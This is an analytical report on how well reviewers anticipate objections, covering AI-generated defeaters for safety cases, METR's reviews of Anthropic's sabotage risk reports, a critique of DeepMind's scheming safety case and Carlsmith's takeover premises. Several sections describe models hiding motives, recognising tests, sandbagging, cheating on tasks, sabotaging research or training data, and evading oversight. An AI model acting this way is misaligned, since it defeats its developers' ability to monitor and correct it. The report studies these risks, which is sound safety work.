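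GiveWell had also red-teamed bed nets before. GiveWell's *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) reports that about five staff spent two weeks full-time on each of four programmes in 2023, or roughly 400 hours per programme. Most had little experience of the subject. They noticed that GiveWell assumed only 5% of people would get a net without a distribution campaign, a figure from trials about 30 years old. They initially estimated that routine distribution in the Democratic Republic of the Congo might reach 25–50% of children under three, which would lower the programme's cost-effectiveness by 15–30%.

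Even that effort missed a serious objection. Between one and four outside experts commented on each programme, but it was only later that someone pointed out signs of publication bias in the research on vitamin A supplements. Publication bias arises when studies with positive results are more likely to be published. One mistake the red team itself listed was that GiveWell had not consulted outside experts more often.

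### A dispute about the workflow

GiveWell expected better models to fix many of the faults in its trial. In *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, an outside developer blamed the workflow, in which GiveWell gave one model all the material and asked it to do everything in a single pass. The developer divided the work among several AI agents. Some raised objections, each within a narrow topic, another checked every citation, and another changed numbers in GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much each objection mattered. Two more then argued over the objections that remained.

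On water chlorination, 28 of the 31 objections (about 90%) passed these checks, and the developer reported no invented citations. The developer compared this rate with GiveWell's 15–30%, but GiveWell's figure is the share of objections that its staff found useful, not the share that the system's own filters accepted. The developer acknowledged that the filters might be too lenient.

A reader pointed out that the choice of model could also explain the improvement, since the developer had used Claude and GiveWell's results came from a GPT model. The developer replied that any decent model would have done the same, but didn't report testing this. A fair test would involve running both workflows on both models and having GiveWell's staff judge all the objections without knowing where they came from.

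GiveWell had suspected that a more complex workflow would bring only marginal gains. Phillips told the developer that GiveWell had since built its own system of several agents, most playing different kinds of critic, and that it performed better than the original. This supports the developer's view that workflow matters, though Phillips gave no figures. In a podcast recorded in August 2026, GiveWell said AI could now catch errors in its cost models under human supervision, but reported "more limited success" using AI to criticise its research.

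### How a defeater attaches to a claim

Engineers who write safety cases can record an objection more precisely than GiveWell did, because a defeater is attached to the particular part of the argument that it attacks. Suppose a safety case claims that a small drone has enough battery charge for its mission. The evidence is a reading of 80% before take-off, and the argument assumes that 80% is enough. Khakzad Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, describe three kinds of defeater, which could apply here as follows:

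| Kind | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The same drone, also charged to 80%, ran out of power on this route yesterday |
| Undermining | The evidence | The battery monitor is badly calibrated |
| Undercutting | The step from the evidence to the claim | 80% is enough in still air, but a strong headwind is blowing |

Recalibrating the monitor would answer the undermining defeater but not the one about the wind. That answer can have its own defeaters, such as a fault in the instrument used for the recalibration. Engineers repeat the process until the remaining doubts seem too small to matter.

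### Matching known defeaters

In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 could come up with defeaters that human analysts had already identified. They used two safety cases. One, with 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 known defeaters, covered a drone's battery. They gave the model one claim at a time and told it to act as an expert safety analyst, but gave it no further information about the system.

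Two of the researchers compared the model's defeaters with the known ones and classified each result as a complete match, a partial match or no match. If they disagreed on whether a match was complete or partial, they counted it as partial. In both cases, the model completely matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It missed 17 of the 123, or 14%. Coverage is about 86% if partial matches count, and could be little more than half if they don't. The task was easier than reviewing a scientific paper, because the model was always given the claim to attack.

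GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so its match rates are weak evidence of what current models can do. The pattern in its misses may be more informative, because it had trouble with defeaters that questioned an unstated assumption. In the CERN case, the protection system monitors for the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The analysts questioned that choice of signal, since a similar one might be mistaken for it, but GPT-3.5's output assumed the choice was correct.

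Gohar and Lutz then kept asking for more defeaters to the drone's battery claims. Some were far-fetched, but five were plausible and not on the known list. In one, the drone uses extra power dodging birds that attack it, which the researchers found happens quite often.

### Experts who disagree

Judging whether a generated defeater is good can be harder than judging whether it matches another one. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed two reviewers' ratings of 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written for the CERN case and for a car's adaptive cruise control. The reviewers scored how well each defeater stated the flaw, its location and the reason for concern. Each part got 0 if it was missing or unsuitable, 1 if generic, and 2 if specific and reasonable.

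Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reviewers gave the same score to 42 of the 75 reasons (56%) in the cruise-control defeaters. They would have agreed on 57% by chance because both gave mostly 2s, so kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa for any part of either safety case was 0.44. Gohar and Lutz's two researchers reached 0.81 when matching defeaters, but they had discussed their decisions with each other.

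The reviewers thought most of the defeaters had some value, and each gave only one 0 for the reasons in the cruise-control case. They disagreed about which reasons were specific enough to be useful, and an engineer needs to know that to decide which defeaters to investigate.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the rating instead, using mainly defeaters the reviewers had agreed on. When they tested it on the disputed ones, it generally agreed with each reviewer more than the reviewers agreed with each other. That was easy to achieve, since they had selected those defeaters because the reviewers disagreed. The program also gave top marks to 40 of 42 reasons in the cruise-control case, while one reviewer gave top marks to 27 and the other to 22. The program's ratings are consistent, but they would hardly help an engineer shorten the list.

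Language models can also review a whole safety case. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) turned established review criteria into formal rules and had four models apply them to cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to help, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary. They measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, but did not measure how many of an independent reviewer's objections the models raised.

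### When a few insiders write the known list

The known defeaters in *CoDefeater* were a form of self-criticism, since one of the researchers supplied the drone list and the CERN defeaters were already part of its safety case. A high match rate shows that a model can reproduce much of what a project's own analysts would think of. That could save the analysts a lot of work, but the match rate doesn't show whether the model would anticipate a regulator's objections.

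A short list of known defeaters can also make the model look more thorough than it is. Suppose a safety case has 40 real defeaters, half obvious and half obscure, and its analysts list 18 obvious ones and two obscure ones. A model that raises 90% of the obvious defeaters and 10% of the obscure ones will match about 82% of the analysts' list but only half of all 40. The analysts can't see this gap, because most of the defeaters the model missed aren't on their list either.

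New defeaters at least show that a list is incomplete. The model added five plausible defeaters to the 20 already in the drone battery case, so the original list covered at most 80% of the total. But the researchers who judged the additions plausible were from the team that had built the case, and the combined list would still lack any defeater that neither they nor the model thought of.

Better lists are hard to find because companies publish few safety cases. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched 20 years of research and ended up with only six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own drone work. They sorted the defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety argument, into seven categories that analysts can use as a checklist, but warn that relying on past cases may make people overlook new kinds of risk.

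A stricter test would use objections from people who didn't help write the case, such as a certification authority or the outside reviewers of an AI developer's safety case. Their lists would also be incomplete, but a model couldn't score well just by reproducing the authors' thinking.

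## Anthropic's risk reports, reviewed inside the company and by METR

In October 2025 Anthropic published an argument that its AI model Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Two reviews of the argument came out with it, one by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR saw confidential material, unlike the outsiders who reviewed Google DeepMind's published safety case.

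Nobody calculated coverage, and the internal review and METR's review were not independent. But the published documents show how many of METR's objections appeared and later disappeared, and describe a mistake that Anthropic found only because METR asked about it.

### One report and two reviews

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe the exercise as practice. Anthropic's safety policy will require an argument of this kind for models that pass a certain level of ability, which Opus 4 had not reached. They call the document a risk report instead of a safety case because it estimates the risk rather than trying to show that it is below a fixed limit.

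Sabotage here means harmful action that a model takes on its own because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developer didn't intend. Anthropic (2025) made three main claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
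3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The third claim depends partly on the second, because Anthropic's main evidence about the model's goals was how it behaved in tests, and good behaviour in tests means less if the model can hide what it is doing. Anthropic then considered nine routes by which sabotage could lead to a catastrophe, such as a model corrupting the training data of a later one. It concluded that the overall risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

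Anthropic's Stress-Testing team exists to criticise work like the risk report. In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, its leader says the company's safety policy requires internal review. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) reports that the team checked facts, did its own analysis and disagreed with some of the risk report's framing. Bowman and colleagues say that the team and METR both accepted the estimate of risk but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. The people who wrote the risk report largely agreed with the reviews, though not with every concern.

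METR began its official review on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received the full text, including passages Anthropic planned to remove before publication, along with sample data from the company's tests. It could also ask staff questions. A few people at METR had already commented informally on earlier drafts.

Soon after the review began, Anthropic also sent METR a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review. If both reviews raise the same objection, METR may have taken it from the draft, so the overlap is only weak evidence that the team anticipated an outside critic's objection. An objection that only METR raised is more informative, because METR had read the team's draft and still found something to add.

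### Seventeen and six, nine and three

METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's conclusion. A significant issue cast real doubt on a claim, but the conclusion still held. A critical issue would probably have affected the conclusion. METR found no critical issues.

An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. After Anthropic revised the report, the final review listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones. The total fell by 11, but some of the final 12 issues were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. Anthropic also settled some points that METR had raised in conversation or other messages.

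One of the three significant remaining issues concerned the reasoning that Opus 4 writes out before it answers. Anthropic had argued that a model with a deceptive motive would almost certainly reveal it in that reasoning or elsewhere. METR replied that a model might have such a motive without ever writing about it, either because training had taught it not to or because it naturally wouldn't. Anthropic's second claim was about complex tasks, and staying silent about a motive may be a simple task.

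METR also thought Anthropic had underestimated evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic thought Opus 4 was too unreliable to recognise tests and adjust its behaviour across hundreds of simulated situations without ever revealing it. METR replied that recognising a test might be easy enough to need no written reasoning, so the test results were weaker evidence about the model's goals than Anthropic thought.

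The remaining issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it rated the complexity of the harmful actions required for two of the nine routes, sabotage of safety research and corruption of training data. METR pointed out that the required complexity probably depends on the company's precautions, and that existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if there were none.

METR still agreed that the risk was low. Opus 4 had limited abilities, and experience with earlier models was reassuring.

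### What the authors admitted and what METR added

Anthropic's authors also criticised their own argument, by qualifying several claims in the text and adding an appendix of improvements that would make the company more confident. The table compares some of those admissions with METR's objections, but not with those in the Stress-Testing team's review. The matching is this report's own interpretation. "Weaker form" means the authors admitted the problem but thought it less serious than METR did.

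| Weakness | Anthropic's authors | METR |
|---|---|---|
| **Both** | | |
| The model may recognise tests | Weaker form: many test prompts look artificial | Significant issue |
| The model may have a motive that it never writes about | Weaker form: its reasoning often omits things that influenced it | Significant issue |
| Finding faults that researchers planted in a model doesn't show that subtler ones would be found | Weaker form: realistic planted faults are hard to make | Minor issue |
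| **METR only** | | |
| The complexity ratings for two routes lack an explanation | Not raised | Significant issue |
| A model that is easy to trick may still be good at complex tasks | Treated being easy to trick as a sign of limited ability | Minor issue |
| A misaligned model could benefit from seeming less able | Considered unlikely | Minor issue |
| It is unclear which pieces of evidence matter most | Not raised | Minor issue |
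| **Authors only** | | |
| Monitoring of AI use inside the company is incomplete | Raised | Advised testing the monitoring, but did not object to its extent |
| Training data needs more systematic checks and records | Raised | Not raised |
| The authors made little use of tools that examine a model's inner workings | Raised | Not raised |

The weaknesses that only the authors listed are mostly missing safeguards and tests, which employees are well placed to notice. METR's additions mostly concern the reasoning. For example, the authors had treated the model's weakness against trick prompts as a sign of limited ability. METR thought the two had little to do with each other, an objection engineers would call an undercutting defeater.

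Part of this contrast comes from the format. The authors' appendix listed possible projects, so it was bound to include many missing safeguards, and METR put its own suggestions for safeguards under recommendations. It would also be odd for authors to list a bad inference among their report's known weaknesses, since they would presumably have removed it if they had recognised it.

The table can't provide a coverage figure. The authors finished the report after METR had commented on it, so some of their admissions may have started as METR's objections, which would inflate the apparent coverage. METR also removed objections from its final list when Anthropic fully accepted them and fixed the text, so the table could understate coverage too. A fair measurement would need separate lists from the authors, the Stress-Testing team and METR, all completed before anyone exchanged drafts.

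### A corrected answer

Early in its review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Several concerned whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn not to cheat, or it may learn not to mention it. The reasoning will look the same in both cases, so the more of this pressure a model has been under, the weaker the evidence its reasoning gives that it doesn't cheat.

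Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and rewrote parts of the report. In the published version, Anthropic blames "internal miscommunications" that "became clear only in response to questions from METR". It adds that working with METR sped up some changes to its practices, and that it had moved away from this kind of pressure in its newer models.

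The mistake mattered because it affected evidence for both the second and third claims. METR could not have found it alone, because it didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model. People at Anthropic could have found it, but whoever wrote the first answer evidently didn't have the right information. A planner who has never seen the drivers' contract can solve the problem by reading it. But in a large company, a colleague may have the contract, and the planner may sincerely believe that it contains nothing important.

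This is the best evidence in the October 2025 documents that an outside critic found something insiders would have missed. The Stress-Testing team had been reviewing the same report, but by Anthropic's account the confusion came to light only through METR's questions. It is less clear that METR's independence was the reason. METR had used a similar checklist when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, and perhaps an Anthropic employee using the same list would have found the confusion too. It may have mattered more that METR asked again after a reassuring answer, which colleagues who trust each other might not have done.

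The correction also relied on Anthropic's honesty. If the company had repeated that the pressure was negligible, METR would have had little basis for disputing it. METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, and Anthropic asked for volunteers. By the time the review came out, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's answers.

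### A stronger model and harsher objections

In February 2026 Anthropic completed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. METR again saw the full text and a draft of the internal review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time METR's two major objections were that evaluation awareness could too easily weaken Anthropic's tests of the model's goals, and that the company had little evidence to show the limits of the model's abilities.

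METR supported the first objection partly with its own data. While measuring what the models could do, it had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the comparison is rough because it had used different equipment and different ways of detecting cheating for the two models. On another set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of attempts. Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR thought it might have missed other things too, although METR didn't take the cheating as a sign of dangerous goals.

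METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment.

METR sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and because of the answers, METR dropped three objections and downgraded a fourth from significant to minor. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic called one set of test results unreliable without saying how well the model had done. METR withdrew this objection after Anthropic told it that the model had done badly. A reviewer without access to these answers would probably have published all four objections at full strength, so access seems to have improved METR's precision. However, people who read only Anthropic's public report couldn't see the information that had settled these points.

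Opus 4.6 did well on a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious extra task without attracting attention. In another private answer, Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

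Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's draft. METR then reviewed the version dated 3 March and dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from its second review, but kept its objections about evaluation awareness.

METR compared the 2026 report with the 2025 one and, in one of its objections, asked Anthropic to restore a condition it had dropped. In 2025 Anthropic had listed conditions that had to hold for its conclusion to apply to later models. One was that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 list left this out, even though Anthropic still argued that sabotage at other developers was unlikely.

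### Sixteen employees

METR's complaint about the lack of evidence on Opus 4.6's abilities was largely about a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on asking the employees whether it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

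Five employees initially gave worrying answers. Three thought the model was likely to meet the threshold, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier standard, or had become more pessimistic about what the model could do on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

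In March METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured people, but it accepted that all five had changed their answers. When it later reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a broader report from February, it learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the answer as a no. METR (2026) called this a significant issue in its original review, published in May. By METR's count, fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one had not directly answered.

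The missing answer was one of 16, and it belonged to someone whose first response had been worrying. METR criticised the survey in its first review but didn't find the mistake until its second. Anthropic had also reviewed the report internally, and the wrong count was still there in late April. Somebody at Anthropic knew the answer was missing, just as the planner knew about the cash wages and the card-only app, but nobody had turned that knowledge into an objection. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text, so it left this issue out of an updated version of the review.

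The other problems with the survey were harder to fix. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could still have reported that none of them thought the model met the threshold. Yet Anthropic used the survey to support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

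Anthropic had also followed up only with the five people who gave worrying answers. It could correct misunderstandings among them but not among the eleven who gave reassuring answers, so any corrections were likely to make the model look less capable. Planners do something similar if they double-check only the objections they dislike. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's title and introduction that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold, and the key question was about abilities "we don't expect to see". METR saw no reason to think the follow-up had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had received only summaries of those conversations.

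METR objected to the argument as well as the survey. Anthropic had ruled out only the full automation of a researcher's work, but AI could still speed up research dramatically by writing the code, running the experiments and analysing the results while people choose the direction. METR suggested that the company also track earlier signs of progress, such as how efficient its algorithms were becoming. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other dangerous fields without arguing why.

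METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. It relied on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months with no credible reports of the model automating an important scientific field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

METR was persuaded by months of public use after the release. That evidence did not exist when the company had to decide whether releasing the model was safe, and similar evidence won't exist when it decides about the next model, so the weak argument will matter more then. A company that asks only whether its critics accepted the conclusion would miss this problem and count the review as a success.

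### The August report

Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August 2026, covered the period up to 15 July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

The report also disclosed a problem that METR's earlier reviews had not hinted at. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for requests related to biological weapons did not run on a system that collected feedback from contractors. About 133 million exchanges passed through the system in those eleven months. A setting meant for internal testing had turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests.

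METR carried out its first three reviews of Anthropic's reports during those months. The reviews covered sabotage and automated research but not the February report's sections on biological and chemical weapons. Even a wider review might not have helped. Anthropic had mentioned in its 2025 report that its misuse filters ran "heavily but not universally on internal traffic", but no outsider could have worked out from this that the contractor system was unprotected. A contractor might have noticed that a particular request went through, but someone had to look inside the system to discover that the filters were off for everyone and the logs were missing.

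Insiders were in a position to find the fault, but it lasted eleven months. People can easily mistake missing logs for an absence of suspicious requests. The case shows that some objections need inside knowledge, but people who have that knowledge may not raise them promptly.

The company disclosed other failures too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), discusses one of them, in which training had again exposed some of a model's written reasoning to pressure from grading. METR's questions had led to a correction on the same subject the year before, but that evidently didn't prevent a similar mistake.

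### What METR can't check or publish

METR's reviews contain dozens of specific objections, and Anthropic changed its reports in response to some of them. But METR depends on Anthropic for much of its information and for permission to publish it. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked all the reviews from October 2025 to May 2026 before publication. Anthropic made no changes to the reviews in 2025. In March 2026, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

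In the March and May reviews, Anthropic also had the right to veto publication but didn't use it. METR was free to tell people that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. METR wants to limit such checks to confidential details in future. Readers would still not see everything behind METR's opinions, because some rest partly on private correspondence with Anthropic.

Much of what METR learns is also hard to verify. In 2025 it couldn't directly check Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing went into Opus 4 than into earlier models, although those estimates supported the argument that Opus 4 was not a dramatic advance. METR can expose honest mistakes by asking questions, as it did with the training pressure and the survey, but this would be much less effective against a company that set out to mislead it.

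In a review of this kind, the developer also chooses the claims and most of the evidence. METR tried a different approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study in which it made its own assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies still had to take part, but METR did not have to start from an argument that one of them had written.

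METR and Anthropic's safety researchers may also overlook the same things, because both groups worry about the same kinds of sabotage, use many of the same concepts and read the same research. Bowman says that METR has no financial ties to Anthropic, but financial independence doesn't prevent shared oversights. Having so much in common with Anthropic's researchers helps METR understand their arguments quickly, but it may also make METR slow to notice what is missing from them.

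The list of routes to catastrophe is a possible example. In 2025 METR agreed that if all nine routes were unlikely, the overall risk of sabotage was low. One of the nine was a model harming Anthropic by leaking its secrets. Anthropic said it was least able to rule out this route, although it was the furthest from a direct catastrophe. The report on Opus 4.6 left it out and listed only eight routes. METR noticed that a condition about other AI developers had disappeared, but it accepted the shorter list of routes without objection. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop the route, but a critic who worried more about stolen technology than about models seizing control would probably have asked for that reason.

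## Published AI safety arguments reviewed by outsiders without inside access

Most outside critics of an AI company can't read its confidential documents or question its staff, as METR did at Anthropic, so they have to work from what the company publishes. Two published arguments already listed their authors' own doubts, so readers can see what outside critics added. One is Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith on whether AI systems might permanently take power from humanity.

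### DeepMind's case and its own doubts

DeepMind's case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reconstructs it, the argument has three main premises:

1. Ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm, and AI models will face oversight at least as strong. A misaligned model would therefore need "top human-level stealth", the ability to avoid notice as well as the most skilled humans.
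2. It would also need basic situational awareness, meaning that it knows facts about itself and its surroundings, such as how people monitor it, and can use them.
3. Five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

The argument is that a model can't cause severe harm if it needs both abilities to do so and lacks one. The review lists 20 defeaters (reasons the argument might fail) and marks 10 of them as doubts DeepMind had already noted.

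| Part of the argument | DeepMind's own doubts | Doubts the reviewers added |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion | None | It covers all harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covers only scheming |
| A model needs both abilities | None | Stealth alone could be enough; so could situational awareness alone; the software around a model can partly supply both |
| Oversight makes stealth necessary | AI may be superhuman in one field, act faster than people or have more opportunities; oversight of AI may be weaker than oversight of people; economic pressure may weaken it | DeepMind gives no evidence of how well oversight works |
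| Situational awareness is necessary | None | Leaked passwords or broad access could replace it; experts don't agree on the level needed |
| The stealth tests | They may be too hard or too specific; they may understate the model's ability; the human comparisons are few and noisy | They mostly test the model without its tools and other software |
| The situational awareness tests | They may be too hard or too specific; they may understate the model's ability | The pass mark is arbitrary; the tests are narrow |

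All of DeepMind's doubts concerned oversight or the tests. According to the review, DeepMind didn't question whether a model needs situational awareness, or whether the conclusion was broader than the argument. DeepMind had designed the tests, which may be why it saw the flaws there. Most of the weaknesses METR added to Anthropic's list also concerned the reasoning.

Ten out of 20 can't be read as 50% coverage, because the reviewers had read DeepMind's doubts and included them in their own list. That list also leaves out objections they raise elsewhere in the review. The matching is debatable too, since the reviewers count the arbitrary pass mark as a new objection but elsewhere quote DeepMind calling its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

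DeepMind also left its own doubts largely unanswered. According to the reviewers, it called them important but expected the case to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why that risk was acceptable. One doubt was that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test. The reviewers built on this, arguing that even a modestly aware model would have the means and a reason to fail tests designed to detect awareness.

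### Standards from other industries

The review team's six members each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They had experience in safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, though some had never worked on a safety case. They set out to show that the model was unsafe to deploy, a technique safety engineers use to counter the authors' confirmation bias.

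Several of the reviewers' objections came from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where mistakes can kill many people. Besides testing the product, companies in those industries have to show that they control changes to it, employ competent staff and listen to people who report problems. For systems that could cause severe harm, engineers typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. The reviewers say that no known method can show this by testing a system from the outside, so no number of tests like DeepMind's sixteen would have met that standard.

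The standard supports a strong objection to the claim that a model "could not" cause severe harm. It is less useful for comparing AI developers, because probably none could meet it. The reviewers say the gaps they found reflect the state of the field and not just DeepMind's work.

They also pointed out that the safety case depends on models lacking abilities DeepMind is trying to build. These abilities are planning, understanding people and knowing their surroundings, all of which make a model more useful. DeepMind limited the case to immediate successors within four months, but didn't say what measurable change in a model would make it stop applying sooner.

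### Accidents as evidence about sabotage

The reviewers' main counterexamples are to the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the stock market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

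In both disasters, someone had access to a system where one change could do enormous damage, and the ordinary checks failed without any skilled concealment. If people can cause that much harm by mistake, a misaligned model with the same access may not need exceptional stealth to cause it on purpose.

DeepMind's case doesn't include a threshold for severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. CrowdStrike's update meets that threshold, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half the required amount. Another DeepMind paper describes severe harm as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and even the CrowdStrike outage might not meet that definition.

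If the CrowdStrike outage qualifies, it refutes the premise as DeepMind worded it, because the premise doesn't mention intent. But the case could survive with a narrower premise, that oversight stops nearly everyone who *tries* to cause severe harm. Accidents are weaker evidence against that premise, because technology companies make huge numbers of changes and disasters come from the rare bad one that gets through, so a saboteur who makes one random bad change would probably fail.

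A saboteur, though, can look for a fault that the checks are likely to miss, and may also resist the repair. Carlsmith (2021) makes this second distinction in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* when he notes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. The accidents therefore show how much damage a single change can do, but not how much skill it takes to do it deliberately.

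The reviewers mention a more relevant example only in passing. The French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader hid unauthorised bets from its controls. The reviewers treat this as another failure of oversight that didn't involve top human-level stealth. DeepMind could reply that a man who deceived a large bank for months was exceptionally good at avoiding notice. DeepMind's argument doesn't define "top human-level" precisely enough to settle this.

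### First impressions and structured steps

After a week studying methods for safety cases, the six reviewers each read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down their doubts. Their combined notes already contained many of the concerns in the final review, and the reviewers could clearly see that the case was incomplete. Reviewers with more experience of AI and safety engineering found problems more readily.

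The later steps added much more detail to some of the objections. When the reviewers went through the tests one by one, they found that nine of DeepMind's eleven situational awareness tests checked whether a model notices that it must change a settings file to finish its task. They concluded that the eleven amounted to about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the case, and that another was weak evidence against it because models had swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

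The reviewers also checked the two sources DeepMind cited for the need for situational awareness, and found that one of them also describes ways that AI can go wrong without it. For the premise about human oversight, DeepMind promised "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had worked in the past.

The review doesn't reproduce the first notes in full, so readers can't count how many objections each step added. No second team spent four months reading without the structure for comparison. Some steps were less productive than others. Two reviewers used a formal theory to weigh the evidence and found the exercise valuable, but couldn't use its results directly.

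The structured steps also lost objections. When the reviewers returned to their first notes at the end, they found four significant points that they hadn't developed:

- The case asks whether the model can scheme, not whether it is inclined to.
- It treats scheming as an ability that a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it partially.
- A model needs no stealth if the monitoring doesn't work.
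- The case claims to be about inability but relies on human oversight, which is a form of control.

The reviewers could recover these points because they had kept their notes, just as the planner could recover the objection about flat phones.

### What the reviewers couldn't find out

DeepMind clarified the intent of its main claim before the review began. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had made the claim broad on purpose, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. DeepMind also had a chance to comment on a draft, but the review doesn't record any comments.

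The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. They judged it as support for a release decision. If it was research, some of their objections are about missing material that DeepMind never meant to provide.

The reviewers also didn't know whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A faulty change matters much more if the model can reach Android or Google Cloud. They had to write their own eleven-part description of the system and their own list of routes to severe harm, though DeepMind may already have had both.

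Private information might answer some of the objections, as Anthropic's replies did for METR, but the reviewers of DeepMind's case had little chance to learn which objections to drop. Other objections didn't require inside access. For example, anyone who read the published case could see that its conclusion covered more than scheming.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith divided his argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. His employer, the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked outsiders to review the report and published twelve of their reviews. It later funded forecasts by 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

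The table compares Carlsmith's original estimates with those of the superforecasters and two reviewers, Ben Garfinkel and Nate Soares. Garfinkel researches AI governance, and Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Soares | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 30% | 85% | 80% |
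| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that seeks power but looks attractive to use | 40% | 15% | 90% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 50% | 95% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all humans | 40% | 30% | 95% | 5% |
| This destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 75% | 100% | 40% |
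| **All six** | **5%** | **0.4%** | **69%** | **1%** |

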